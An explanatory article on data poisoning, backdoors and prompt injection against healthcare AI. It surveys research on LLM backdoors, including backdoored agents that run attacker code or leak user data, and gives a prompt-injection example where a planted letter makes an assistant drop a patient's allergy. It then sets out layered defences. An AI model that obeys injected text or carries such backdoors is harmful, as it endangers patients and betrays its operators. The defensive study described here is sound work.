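# Layered security controls against data poisoning and adversarial inputs in AI systems that handle sensitive personal data

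## Poisoning, adversarial inputs and layered controls

Data poisoning and adversarial inputs are the two main ways to attack a machine-learning system through the data it handles. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters the examples a model learns from. An adversarial input is one built to mislead a model that has already been trained. Both attacks threaten systems that make decisions about people from health records, faces, credit files or job applications, where a wrong output can delay a diagnosis or deny an applicant a loan. No single known control stops either attack, so organisations combine several, a practice security engineers call defence in depth.

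### How data moves through an AI system

A hypothetical hospital network has two AI systems. One is a triage model that reads chest X-rays and puts the urgent ones at the top of the radiologists' queue. The network retrains it periodically, most recently on 1,000,000 images, 250 of which an insider had poisoned. The other system is a language-model assistant that reads patient records, answers clinicians' questions about them and drafts letters. The numbers come from an invented case in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026), where a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

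A technician takes an X-ray and sends it to the hospital's picture archive. A radiologist may then label the image "collapsed lung", or a program may extract the finding from the written report. During training, an algorithm goes through the labelled images several times and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels. Engineers test the model on images they held back, then deploy it to assign urgency scores to new X-rays. Some months later, the hospital network adds the newer images to the collection and trains the model again.

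Language models take in data at several stages. A developer trains the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then the developer or a customer fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset for a particular job. When a user asks a question, many applications also search for relevant records and add them to the model's prompt. A patient's file can reach the model this way without having been in its training data.

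*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides the AI system life cycle into six stages, from planning to monitoring. It recommends that organisations verify a system again each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and protect that data as strictly as the original training set. Retraining can introduce poisoned data that was not present during the first round of checks.

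### Four terms

The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker controls and knows, and the attacker's goal. The goal may be to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information from it. With generative models, attackers may also want to get around restrictions on use.

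In **data poisoning**, an attacker who controls part of the training data inserts or modifies examples. An insider might relabel X-rays of collapsed lungs as normal so that the triage model learns to rank such cases low. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, which usually shows up as a drop in its ordinary test scores. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for a few chosen cases or for one group of patients. In "clean-label" attacks, the labels are correct and the attacker manipulates only the content of the examples.

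A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. In the hospital network, the insider could add a faint square to the corner of 250 X-rays that show urgent conditions and label them all "not urgent". The model would then work normally until it received an X-ray with the square. An attacker who uses an artificial mark must also get it into the later image. Abtahi's case doesn't require this, because the patients' own characteristics trigger the error. It is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning.

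An **adversarial input** is an input crafted to make a deployed model err or act against its operator's wishes. The textbook example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice. A radiologist still sees a collapsed lung, but the model's score falls from urgent to routine. Real attackers often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face verification that US state agencies used for benefit claims, including attempts with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing optimal changes to them.

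In **prompt injection**, the form that adversarial inputs take against language models, text or an image carries instructions that the model follows as if its operator had given them. It works because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. Suppose an outside clinic's referral letter contains a line telling any AI system to omit the patient's penicillin allergy from its summary. A doctor asks the assistant for a summary, the software pastes in the letter, and the summary leaves out the allergy. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the person who planted the text never uses the assistant, and the person who does use it is often the victim. Researchers have also used this technique to make models send users' private files to an outside web address.

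Poisoning is harder in practice than attacking a finished model because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from its conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Google's Gmail spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. None of these systems made medical or credit decisions, and Abtahi's health care scenarios are threat models, not incidents. The documented cases do show that attackers exploit updates, and a hospital that retrains on its own archive also depends on updates.

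### Telling an attack from an accident

Training sets contain many errors that nobody planted. Labelling errors are the simplest kind, as when a program reads "no sign of collapsed lung" and records a collapsed lung. Bias arises when the data under-represents some patients or reflects past unequal care, so the model serves those patients worse. Drift occurs after training, when the hospital buys new scanners or a new disease spreads and the patterns in the old images no longer fit. Poisoning differs in that someone chose the errors for their effect. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy for that reason, and the NSA treats poisoned data and drift as separate risks.

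The distinction is hard to apply in practice. If 2% of the million labels were wrong by accident, the 250 poisoned images would be among 20,000 innocent mistakes. Random mistakes vary and partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned images all teach the model the same false association. Quality checks look for mislabelling and technical faults, and Abtahi argues that carefully made poison passes them. The effects can also be mistaken for a familiar health disparity, as when a model misses cancers in one ethnic group. In Abtahi's hypothetical case, nobody recognises the sabotage until an epidemiological review years later.

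The same difficulty arises in theory. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, showed that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without making some assumption about the attack. Inspecting the images may therefore not show whether someone made a mistake or attacked the system, so investigators need to know who added or changed each image. Relabelling fixes a mistake, but after an attack the hospital also has to find everything else that the same account touched.

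### What is special about sensitive personal data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories of personal data" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories cover health and genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. *The eData Guide to GDPR*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes the regulation's stated reason, that processing such data could create "significant risks to the fundamental rights and freedoms" of the person concerned.

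US law regulates personal data by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information, which it calls protected health information, when it is held by insurers, most care providers or their contractors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit files, which are not on the Article 9 list. A job application may look like ordinary personal data but still reveal a disability or union membership.

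Attackers benefit from the number of people who may legitimately write to such data. Abtahi counts radiology technicians, pathology staff, records clerks, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could insert poisoned examples during their normal work, at any of hundreds of collection points. A bank can restrict who moves money far more tightly than a hospital can restrict who adds to a chart. Tampering is also harder to look for, because an outside expert can't just download a million patients' X-rays to inspect them. Many institutions also avoid large-scale searches across identifiable records for fear of breaking privacy law, although both HIPAA and the GDPR leave some room for security work.

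Averages can hide the harm to particular people. Suppose one group of patients accounts for 1 in 100 urgent cases, and a poisoned model begins to miss half of that group's cases. Across the network, the share of urgent cases that the model catches drops by only half a percentage point.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, each attempt is an input containing the trigger. If 100 urgent X-rays carry the faint square and the model marks 80 of them "not urgent", the rate is 80%. The rate doesn't measure how likely anyone is to get poisoned images into the archive.

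**Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. A good backdoor barely changes it, so a hospital can validate a poisoned model in the usual way and find nothing wrong. Defences can lower clean accuracy, and a control that blocks attacks but makes the model miss more disease may do more harm than good.

The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless records or inputs that a detector flags. Even with a 1% false alarm rate, a detector would flag about 10,000 harmless images in the hospital's collection. If it also caught all 250 poisoned images, only about 1 in 41 flagged images would be poisoned, and someone would have to review every flagged image.

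All these numbers depend on how hard the tester tried. An **adaptive attack** is designed with knowledge of the defence, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against adaptive ones. A low success rate for attackers who knew nothing of the defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

### Defence in depth

Layered defence is a military idea. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the NSA with first applying it to network security. In February 2000 the US military's Joint Staff explained the idea to its personnel with a short history of castles. The eleventh-century wooden keep burned. Builders in the twelfth century replaced it with a tall stone one, which was stronger, but its defenders could not fight back. By the thirteenth century an attacker faced a wet ditch, two rings of wall and a fortified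 gatehouse, with defenders shooting from the towers.

Two points in that brochure apply well to machine learning. Castle guards also watched the people inside, because treachery was a common way to take a castle, and a technician with a valid login is a similar insider. The Joint Staff also warned that repeating the same method on successive barriers may not work against varied attacks, and advised pairing safeguards so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, two screening tools that both look for unusual images will probably both miss a poisoned image that looks ordinary.

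The case for layered controls is stronger in machine learning than in some other areas of security. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that designers assume some prompt injection attacks will succeed and build the rest of the system accordingly.

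Some controls prevent an attack, for example by blocking technicians from altering last year's images in the archive. Others detect an attack, for instance by flagging a batch of X-rays that share an odd mark. A control can also limit the damage. An assistant that cannot send messages outside the hospital cannot email a patient's file to a stranger, even if a malicious letter contains instructions to do so. Recovery means restoring an earlier model, tracing the bad data and finding the patients whose results it affected. An organisation that invests only in prevention is poorly prepared for an attack that gets through.

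The NSA and its partners recommend ten practices for securing the data of AI systems, including tracking where data came from and repeating risk assessments. NIST is still adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 2026, when an executive order on federal terminology changed the name to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. By then, NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models. The table below lists controls in the order they apply to data.

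| Layer | Chest X-ray model | Records assistant | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and provenance | Only named staff can add or relabel images, and a signed log records each change | The log shows who added each document to a record | Prevent |
| Screening | Tools search the images for poison and the trained model for backdoors | Engineers vet fine-tuning data and any model from an outside supplier | Detect |
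| Training | The training method caps the influence of any one contributor | The same cap applies during fine-tuning | Limit |
| Inputs | Checks look for manipulated X-rays before the model scores them | Software separates record text from the operator's instructions and restricts the assistant's tools | Prevent and limit |
| Outputs and monitoring | Radiologists review cases where two models disagree | A filter stops patient data from leaving the hospital | Detect and limit |
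| Recovery | Engineers restore an earlier model, remove the poison and retrain | Staff delete the malicious document and check past answers | Recover |

No single attack has to get through all six layers. The insider's 250 images have to pass the access, screening and training controls, but an X-ray altered after the model is in service bypasses the checks on training data. The clinic's referral letter also bypasses them because it enters the record later, through a legitimate channel, and only the input and output controls can then stop it from affecting the summary the doctor reads. A hospital with six layers may therefore have only two that apply to a given attack, and it must test whether those two protect more than the better one alone.

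## How poisoned data enters and how little is needed

To poison one of the hospital network's models, an attacker has to get data into its training set. The training data comes from the hospital network's own staff, other institutions, the web and the companies that sell it models. The hospital network controls some of these sources much better than others.

### Entry points

The chest X-ray model learns from the picture archive, where technicians store images as part of their job. Abtahi assumes an insider who can add records through that job and knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but has no access to its code or the computers that train it. An attacker can also poison the labels. If a program extracts them from written reports, anyone who can edit a report can change a label without opening the image.

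The records assistant has more entry points. Hospitals can tune a language model on clinicians' feedback about its answers, and these feedback datasets are small. In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an insider plants 100 to 200 biased examples among 1,000 to 5,000, or 2% to 20% of the total. The model learns to favour a particular drug, and the bias looks like ordinary variation in prescribing.

AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a written note, add a loop. Their notes go into patients' records, and the hospital may later train other models on those records, or retrain the scribe itself. A falsehood that a patient told one doctor can then influence several systems. (A planted document that the assistant only retrieves to answer a question leaves the model unchanged, so it belongs with prompt injection.)

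Data from partner institutions is harder to check. Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records to a shared model, and 250 of one hospital's records are poisoned. The poisoned records are 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the whole. In federated learning, institutions keep their data and send model updates to a coordinator that combines them. The coordinator never sees the records, so only the hospital that holds the poisoned ones could find them by inspection, and that hospital may be the attacker.

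The hospital does not control the web text that language models learn from. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in saved copies of those pages with planted text. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed one open dataset's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to plant text on roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting, but they warn that the estimate may be too high because some sites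 block bots in ways a saved page doesn't show. No text planted in online advertisements got through.

A purchased model carries the effects of whatever data its developer trained it on. In Abtahi's supply-chain scenario, an attacker plants 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples at a vendor, and 50 to 200 institutions then use the vendor's model. Developing a model in-house does not remove the risk, since most hospitals would start from a model that someone else trained, and their own insiders could still reach the data.

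### The 250-document experiments

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the data an attacker controlled, often 0.1%. For a large language model, even that share is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

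The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor just as well despite seeing over 20 times as much clean text.

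Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which matters more to hospitals because they rarely train a language model from scratch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

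Souly and colleagues suggest two reasons why clean data doesn't dilute the poison. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however many clean steps come in between. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so almost nothing there contradicts what the model learned from the poison. But when they gave another model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

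Souly and colleagues say that behaviours more complex than producing gibberish might need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, when developers later teach a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests.

### Survival through later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When a user's request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path, the backdoored agent tried to download and run the attacker's program.

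The backdoor remained after all the clean training. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The poisoned documents read like normal technical prose, which leaves little for a filter to detect.

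However, 0.1% of that dataset is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents in a single training run, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. That trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with about 500,000 documents, so the test doesn't show how well 2,500 would work with an ordinary file path as the trigger. Still, 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor.

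Training on clean data deactivates some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse, and the trigger then worked over 90% of the time. In a related test with 0.5% poison, the backdoor stopped working after a round of clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model.

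The effect of model size is also unsettled. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data then reduced the bias from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in their smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest. Larger models kept less of this poison, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. A hospital therefore can't assume that a vendor's later training has cleaned a model, or that a bigger model is safer.

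### Does the count carry over to medical images?

Whether the count or the share matters depends partly on the attacker's goal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied crude poisoning of language models. They compared a poisoned model's perplexity on clean test text with that of a matching model trained without poison. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase Δ roughly follows a power law:

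Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

The researchers fitted the constants C and a to their results, and both vary with model size and training time. In a standard smooth model of learning, a would equal 2, so doubling the share of poison would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues explain with a model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Whatever the exponent, the damage grows with the share of poison, so an attacker needs more poison to ruin a model trained on more data.

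*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provides the best evidence that backdooring an image model takes a constant number of poisoned images, regardless of dataset size. The paper tests attacks on models that learn to match images with captions, a method that some medical models also use. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it held up in datasets of up to about a million images but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. The count seems to matter most above some threshold, and with too few poisoned images, dilution in a larger dataset helps the defender.

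The hospital's triage model learns from fixed labels instead of captions, and for that kind of classifier the evidence is mixed on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the dataset. Success should have stayed level if only the share mattered, or risen with the size of the dataset if only the number mattered, but it showed no consistent trend. *Checkerboard* (2026), a test of backdoors in image classifiers, used 20 poisoned images in a set of 162,770 faces but 520 in a set of 129,395 varied photographs. These were the amounts the researchers chose, not the minimum that would work, but they don't suggest that one number applies to every dataset.

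The poisoned share of a single class may also matter. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which tests a detector on medical images, gives a formula for this share. If the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset, and the attacker relabels a share p of the dataset to join it, the poisoned share of that class is p/(q + p). Suppose the hospital's insider labels 250 urgent X-rays "not urgent", a class that already has 800,000 images. The poison is then about 0.03% of the class. If the insider instead gives them the label of a rare finding with only 1,000 genuine examples, the poison is 20% of the class. The paper uses the formula to analyse the detector, and the formula does not predict whether an attack will work.

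The detector's tests used poison rates of 1% and 5%, which would be 10,000 and 50,000 images in the hospital's archive of a million X-rays. Carlini and Terzis's result makes it plausible that 250 poisoned images would be enough, although none of these experiments establishes that. A hospital would be unwise to rely on the size of its archive for protection.

### What the health care estimates rest on

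Abtahi reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

The evidence for medical images is thinner than that summary implies. For convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier, Abtahi's table of results gives a range of 100 to 500 poisoned images and cites a 2019 paper by Gu and colleagues. The table describes the tests as laboratory benchmarks on general image collections, plus "some medical imaging datasets". For vision transformers, a newer type, it cites a conference paper from February 2018, more than two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. An appendix lists further references. The medical evidence for language models is more direct. Alber and colleagues (2025) corrupted 0.001% of such models' training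 tokens, and the models repeated more medical errors.

Abtahi's explanation for the constant count is also incomplete. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But training repeats clean samples just as often, so the proportion of poisoned samples stays the same.

Abtahi then applies these findings to eight hypothetical attacks. The times to detection are expert judgments, not measurements.

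| Target | Way in | Assumed poison | Estimated time to detection | Abtahi's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | 250–300 of 1,000,000 images | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Insider with access to feedback | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider who submits fake feedback | No figure | 3–6 months | Medium |
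| Shared pathology model | One of 20–50 partner institutions | Poisoned model updates | More than a year | Medium |
| All models trained on patient records | Fake patients | 200–500 people, under 0.1% of the data | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past triage records | 300–500 records | More than a year | Low |
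| Purchased medical model | Vendor insider, competitor or foreign state | 1,000–2,000 samples | More than a year | Medium |

"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that Abtahi extrapolated with considerable uncertainty. No scenario is rated "high", which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. A hospital can use the table to decide where to look for weaknesses, but it shouldn't use the table's delays to calculate risk.

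### The radiology insider

In the pneumonia scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to the archive, and the model learns to miss pneumonia in one group of patients when it is next retrained. These errors, like the missed cancers in Abtahi's other case, could look like a known health disparity.

The hardest step for the attacker is probably getting the model to learn the false rule. Because the trigger is membership of a group rather than an artificial mark, the archive already contains correctly labelled pneumonia cases with that trigger. If there are 10,000 correct cases, 250 false ones make up about 2.4% of the total, and the model may treat them as noise. If there are only 300 correct cases, the false ones make up 45%. The same insider could therefore do much more damage to a small group than to a large one, and the number of poisoned samples needed in experiments with artificial marks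 may not apply to either.

This also suggests that a hospital should check the pneumonia-related images from the small group. A second reading of all 550 would cover all 250 poisoned images, though the hospital would have to think to look there. A random sample of 1,000 images from the whole archive would contain 0.25 poisoned images on average.

### The fake patients

The fake-patient scenario requires no access to the hospital's computers. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people, who book appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, such as unusual heart complaints that they play down. AI scribes record what they say. The visits are real and the bills are accurate, so ordinary fraud checks find nothing wrong. When the health system retrains its models on the accumulated records, the models learn to treat similar complaints as harmless. The recruits are presumably healthy,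 so their normal test results would seem to confirm that the complaints are harmless.

Abtahi estimates that the attack would cost $100 to $400 per person, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. That seems low for more than a year of cooperation, and it leaves out the risk of exposure. Privacy law could make a coordinated group of visitors harder to spot, but it is less plausible that several hundred recruits would keep the secret, since any one of them could report the scheme or mention it to a friend. Real patients with the same complaints would also keep arriving, and some would turn out to have heart disease, which would add contrary examples to the records. Abtahi knows of no precedent and rates confidence in the scenario as low.

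The scenario exposes a gap in access controls. A signed log would correctly record that an authorised scribe wrote each note during a real appointment, but it could not be used to check whether the patient had told the truth.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Some attackers want the personal data itself. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether a model was trained on it. This can reveal a diagnosis, because if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, anyone whose record was used probably has or had cancer. The attacker learns much less if the training data came from a general X-ray archive.

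In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1% of a training set can make inference attacks on chosen records 10 to 100 times more effective. The attacker adds copies of a person's record with false labels, so the model's answer for that record depends heavily on whether the genuine record was in the training data. One hospital in a shared project could use this to learn about another hospital's patients without seeing their files, even if encryption protected the training process.

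Later researchers moved the attack to other entry points. Wen and colleagues (2024) tampered with pretrained models so that the models leaked more about the data customers later used to fine-tune them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Pei in which a backdoored agent used its tools to send out stored user data. A hospital that buys a model therefore has to consider what the model might disclose as well as whether its answers are right.

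Some patients are highly exposed to privacy attacks even when a model has not been poisoned. Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested this in "Disparate privacy risks from medical AI" (*Nature*, June 2026). According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, they attacked models trained on seven established medical datasets, including 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. Earlier tests had suggested that such attacks did no better than chance.

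Knolle explains in the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that those tests measured the average risk across all patients. When the team measured each patient's risk separately, the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but identified some patients with nearly 100% certainty. An average can easily hide these patients. If an attack is always right about 1 patient in 1,000 and right half the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 50.05%.

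The attacks worked best on patients from groups with few examples in the data. Nature Asia lists racial minorities, under-represented socioeconomic groups, the less common gender in the dataset and people with rare diseases. Their records are more distinctive, so the model retains more about each person. Larger models were also more vulnerable.

The attacker in this study needs access to the model, enough computing power to train comparable models, and a copy of the person's record, which might come from an earlier data breach. The hospital can't undo that breach, but it can restrict who uses the model. The researchers recommend strict access controls and an assessment of the risk to individual patients before a hospital releases a model.

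## Controlling who can change data and models

The first layer of defence restricts who can write to the training data and the models, and records every change. It works even if nobody recognises a poisoned image, which is useful because a careful attacker makes these images look ordinary. The same controls apply to models that the hospital network buys or downloads, since an attacker who can edit a model file doesn't need to poison its training data.

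### How a batch of X-rays reaches the model

Suppose one of the network's clinics submits 20,000 new X-rays for the triage model's next retraining. The archive first verifies their source. The clinic's imaging system presents a digital certificate, and each technician logs in with a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The archive rejects images from unknown machines and shared logins.

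The clinic's software then calculates a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The software lists the hashes in a manifest, along with each image's label, the time it was added and the account that added it. The manifest has to include the labels because relabelling an image can leave the image file, and therefore its hash, unchanged.

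Next, the software hashes the manifest and signs the hash with a private key that only the clinic holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Sigstore, the open signing framework that *Sentry* (2025) builds on, also signs a short hash instead of the full content, so even a huge dataset needs just one small signature.

The batch then goes into quarantine on an isolated system. In guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends using automated tests there to check outside data for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The hospital also recomputes the hashes to confirm that the data did not change in transit.

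A second person who did not help label the batch approves or rejects it. If it passes, the archive adds it to a new version of the dataset and freezes that version as a snapshot with its own hash and signature. Corrections go into later snapshots.

When training starts, the software checks the snapshot's signature again. If the check fails, engineers should abort the training and audit the whole database, according to May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners. If it passes, the software trains the model and writes a signed record linking the model to the snapshot. SLSA, a framework for recording how developers build software, offers a format for these records. They identify the system that ran the build, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the input components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). If someone finds poison in the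 clinic's batch a year later, the hospital can list every model trained on it and return to an earlier snapshot.

### What a matching hash shows

A matching hash shows that an image and its label have not changed since the clinic signed them, but not that the label was right. If an insider marks a collapsed lung as normal before the software signs the manifest, the hash will still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that the hashes and signatures of downloaded datasets do not cover changes made before publication.

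The check still makes the insider's job harder. Without it, someone with access to the archive could relabel 250 X-rays from past years without being detected, but the check would show that the altered labels no longer match the signed snapshot. The insider would have to attach the false labels to new images or submit them as corrections, under a named account, and get an approver to accept them.

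Harmless changes, such as removing patients' names from the image files or resizing the images for training, also change each file's hash. The NSA therefore recommends that organisations store each lasting change as a new entry with a description, and that the person who made the change sign it. Investigators can then trace a training image back to the original X-ray.

### Permissions, approval and logs

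Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its owner's job requires. Technicians can add images but cannot edit existing ones. Radiologists can propose labels but cannot approve their own, and engineers can read a snapshot but cannot change it. An insider who writes a false label then needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague to get it into the training set. An administrator who can grant permissions could remove these limits, so granting permissions should also require two people.

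How much protection approval gives depends on how well reviewers check the data. Nobody will reread 20,000 X-rays, but reviewers could check a random 1% of every batch. Over a million images, they would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. However, they would have to read 10,000 images, and if 2% of ordinary labels are wrong, they would also find about 200 accidental labeling errors. They would draw only two or three poisoned images on average, and those would look like more labeling errors.

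Logs make such errors easier to interpret. If several come from one account, reviewers can pull everything else that account added. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, where users can add entries but not erase them, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. The hospital should keep this ledger out of reach of the people whose changes it records, though even a perfect log would not expose Abtahi's fake patients.

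### Limiting what each account can add

A contribution limit caps how many records from any one source can enter the training set. If an attacker wants to place P images, each account may add c images per retraining cycle, and the attacker can wait r cycles, the number of accounts needed is

n = P ÷ (c × r), rounded up.

If each account can add at most 20 images per training cycle, an insider who wants to place 250 in one cycle needs 13 accounts (250 ÷ 20 = 12.5) and must recruit 12 colleagues or steal their logins. An attacker willing to wait needs fewer. Four accounts are enough over four cycles, and one is enough over 13, which takes more than three years if the network retrains every three months. To block this slower attack, the hospital can also cap each account's total across all cycles.

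The limit works only if accounts match people one to one, because a person who can create accounts can create 13 of them. The program that extracts labels from written reports might use a single account for the whole network, so the hospital should count each label toward the limit of the radiologist who wrote the report.

A limit of 20 X-rays per technician would also discard much of the new data. If 400 technicians add 100,000 X-rays per cycle, the limit would let in at most 8,000 and discard at least 92%. The discarded images would include rare findings and patients from small groups, which could make those groups easier to poison. Each technician adds 250 X-rays on average, the same number the attacker wants to place. Raising the limit to 250 would keep much more of the data but allow one insider to place all the poison in one cycle.

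Random selection makes a low limit more effective. Suppose an insider hides 250 poisoned images among 2,500 uploads, and the software picks 20 uploads at random. On average, two of the 20 will be poisoned. The hospital could also apply the low limit only where people normally contribute little, such as changes to old labels, since someone who normally corrects five labels a cycle has no good reason to correct 250.

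Limits on whole institutions are harder to set. For the 50 hospitals that share a model, a limit low enough to exclude 250 poisoned records among one hospital's 20,000 would also exclude nearly all of its genuine records. The hospitals have to either rely on each other to limit their own staff or use a training method that limits each hospital's influence on the model.

### Data from the web

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Besides controls on provenance and changes, the agencies recommend that organisations encrypt data, process it on trusted infrastructure and erase it securely from drives they retire. They also recommend giving a system's outputs the same security classification as its inputs.

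The agencies' advice on web data matters most to companies that train large models, whose products a hospital may then buy. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because later users get different images from the ones the list's compilers saw. The agencies say that about $1,000 often buys enough domains for an effective attack, and that $60 can be enough for the COYO-700M dataset.

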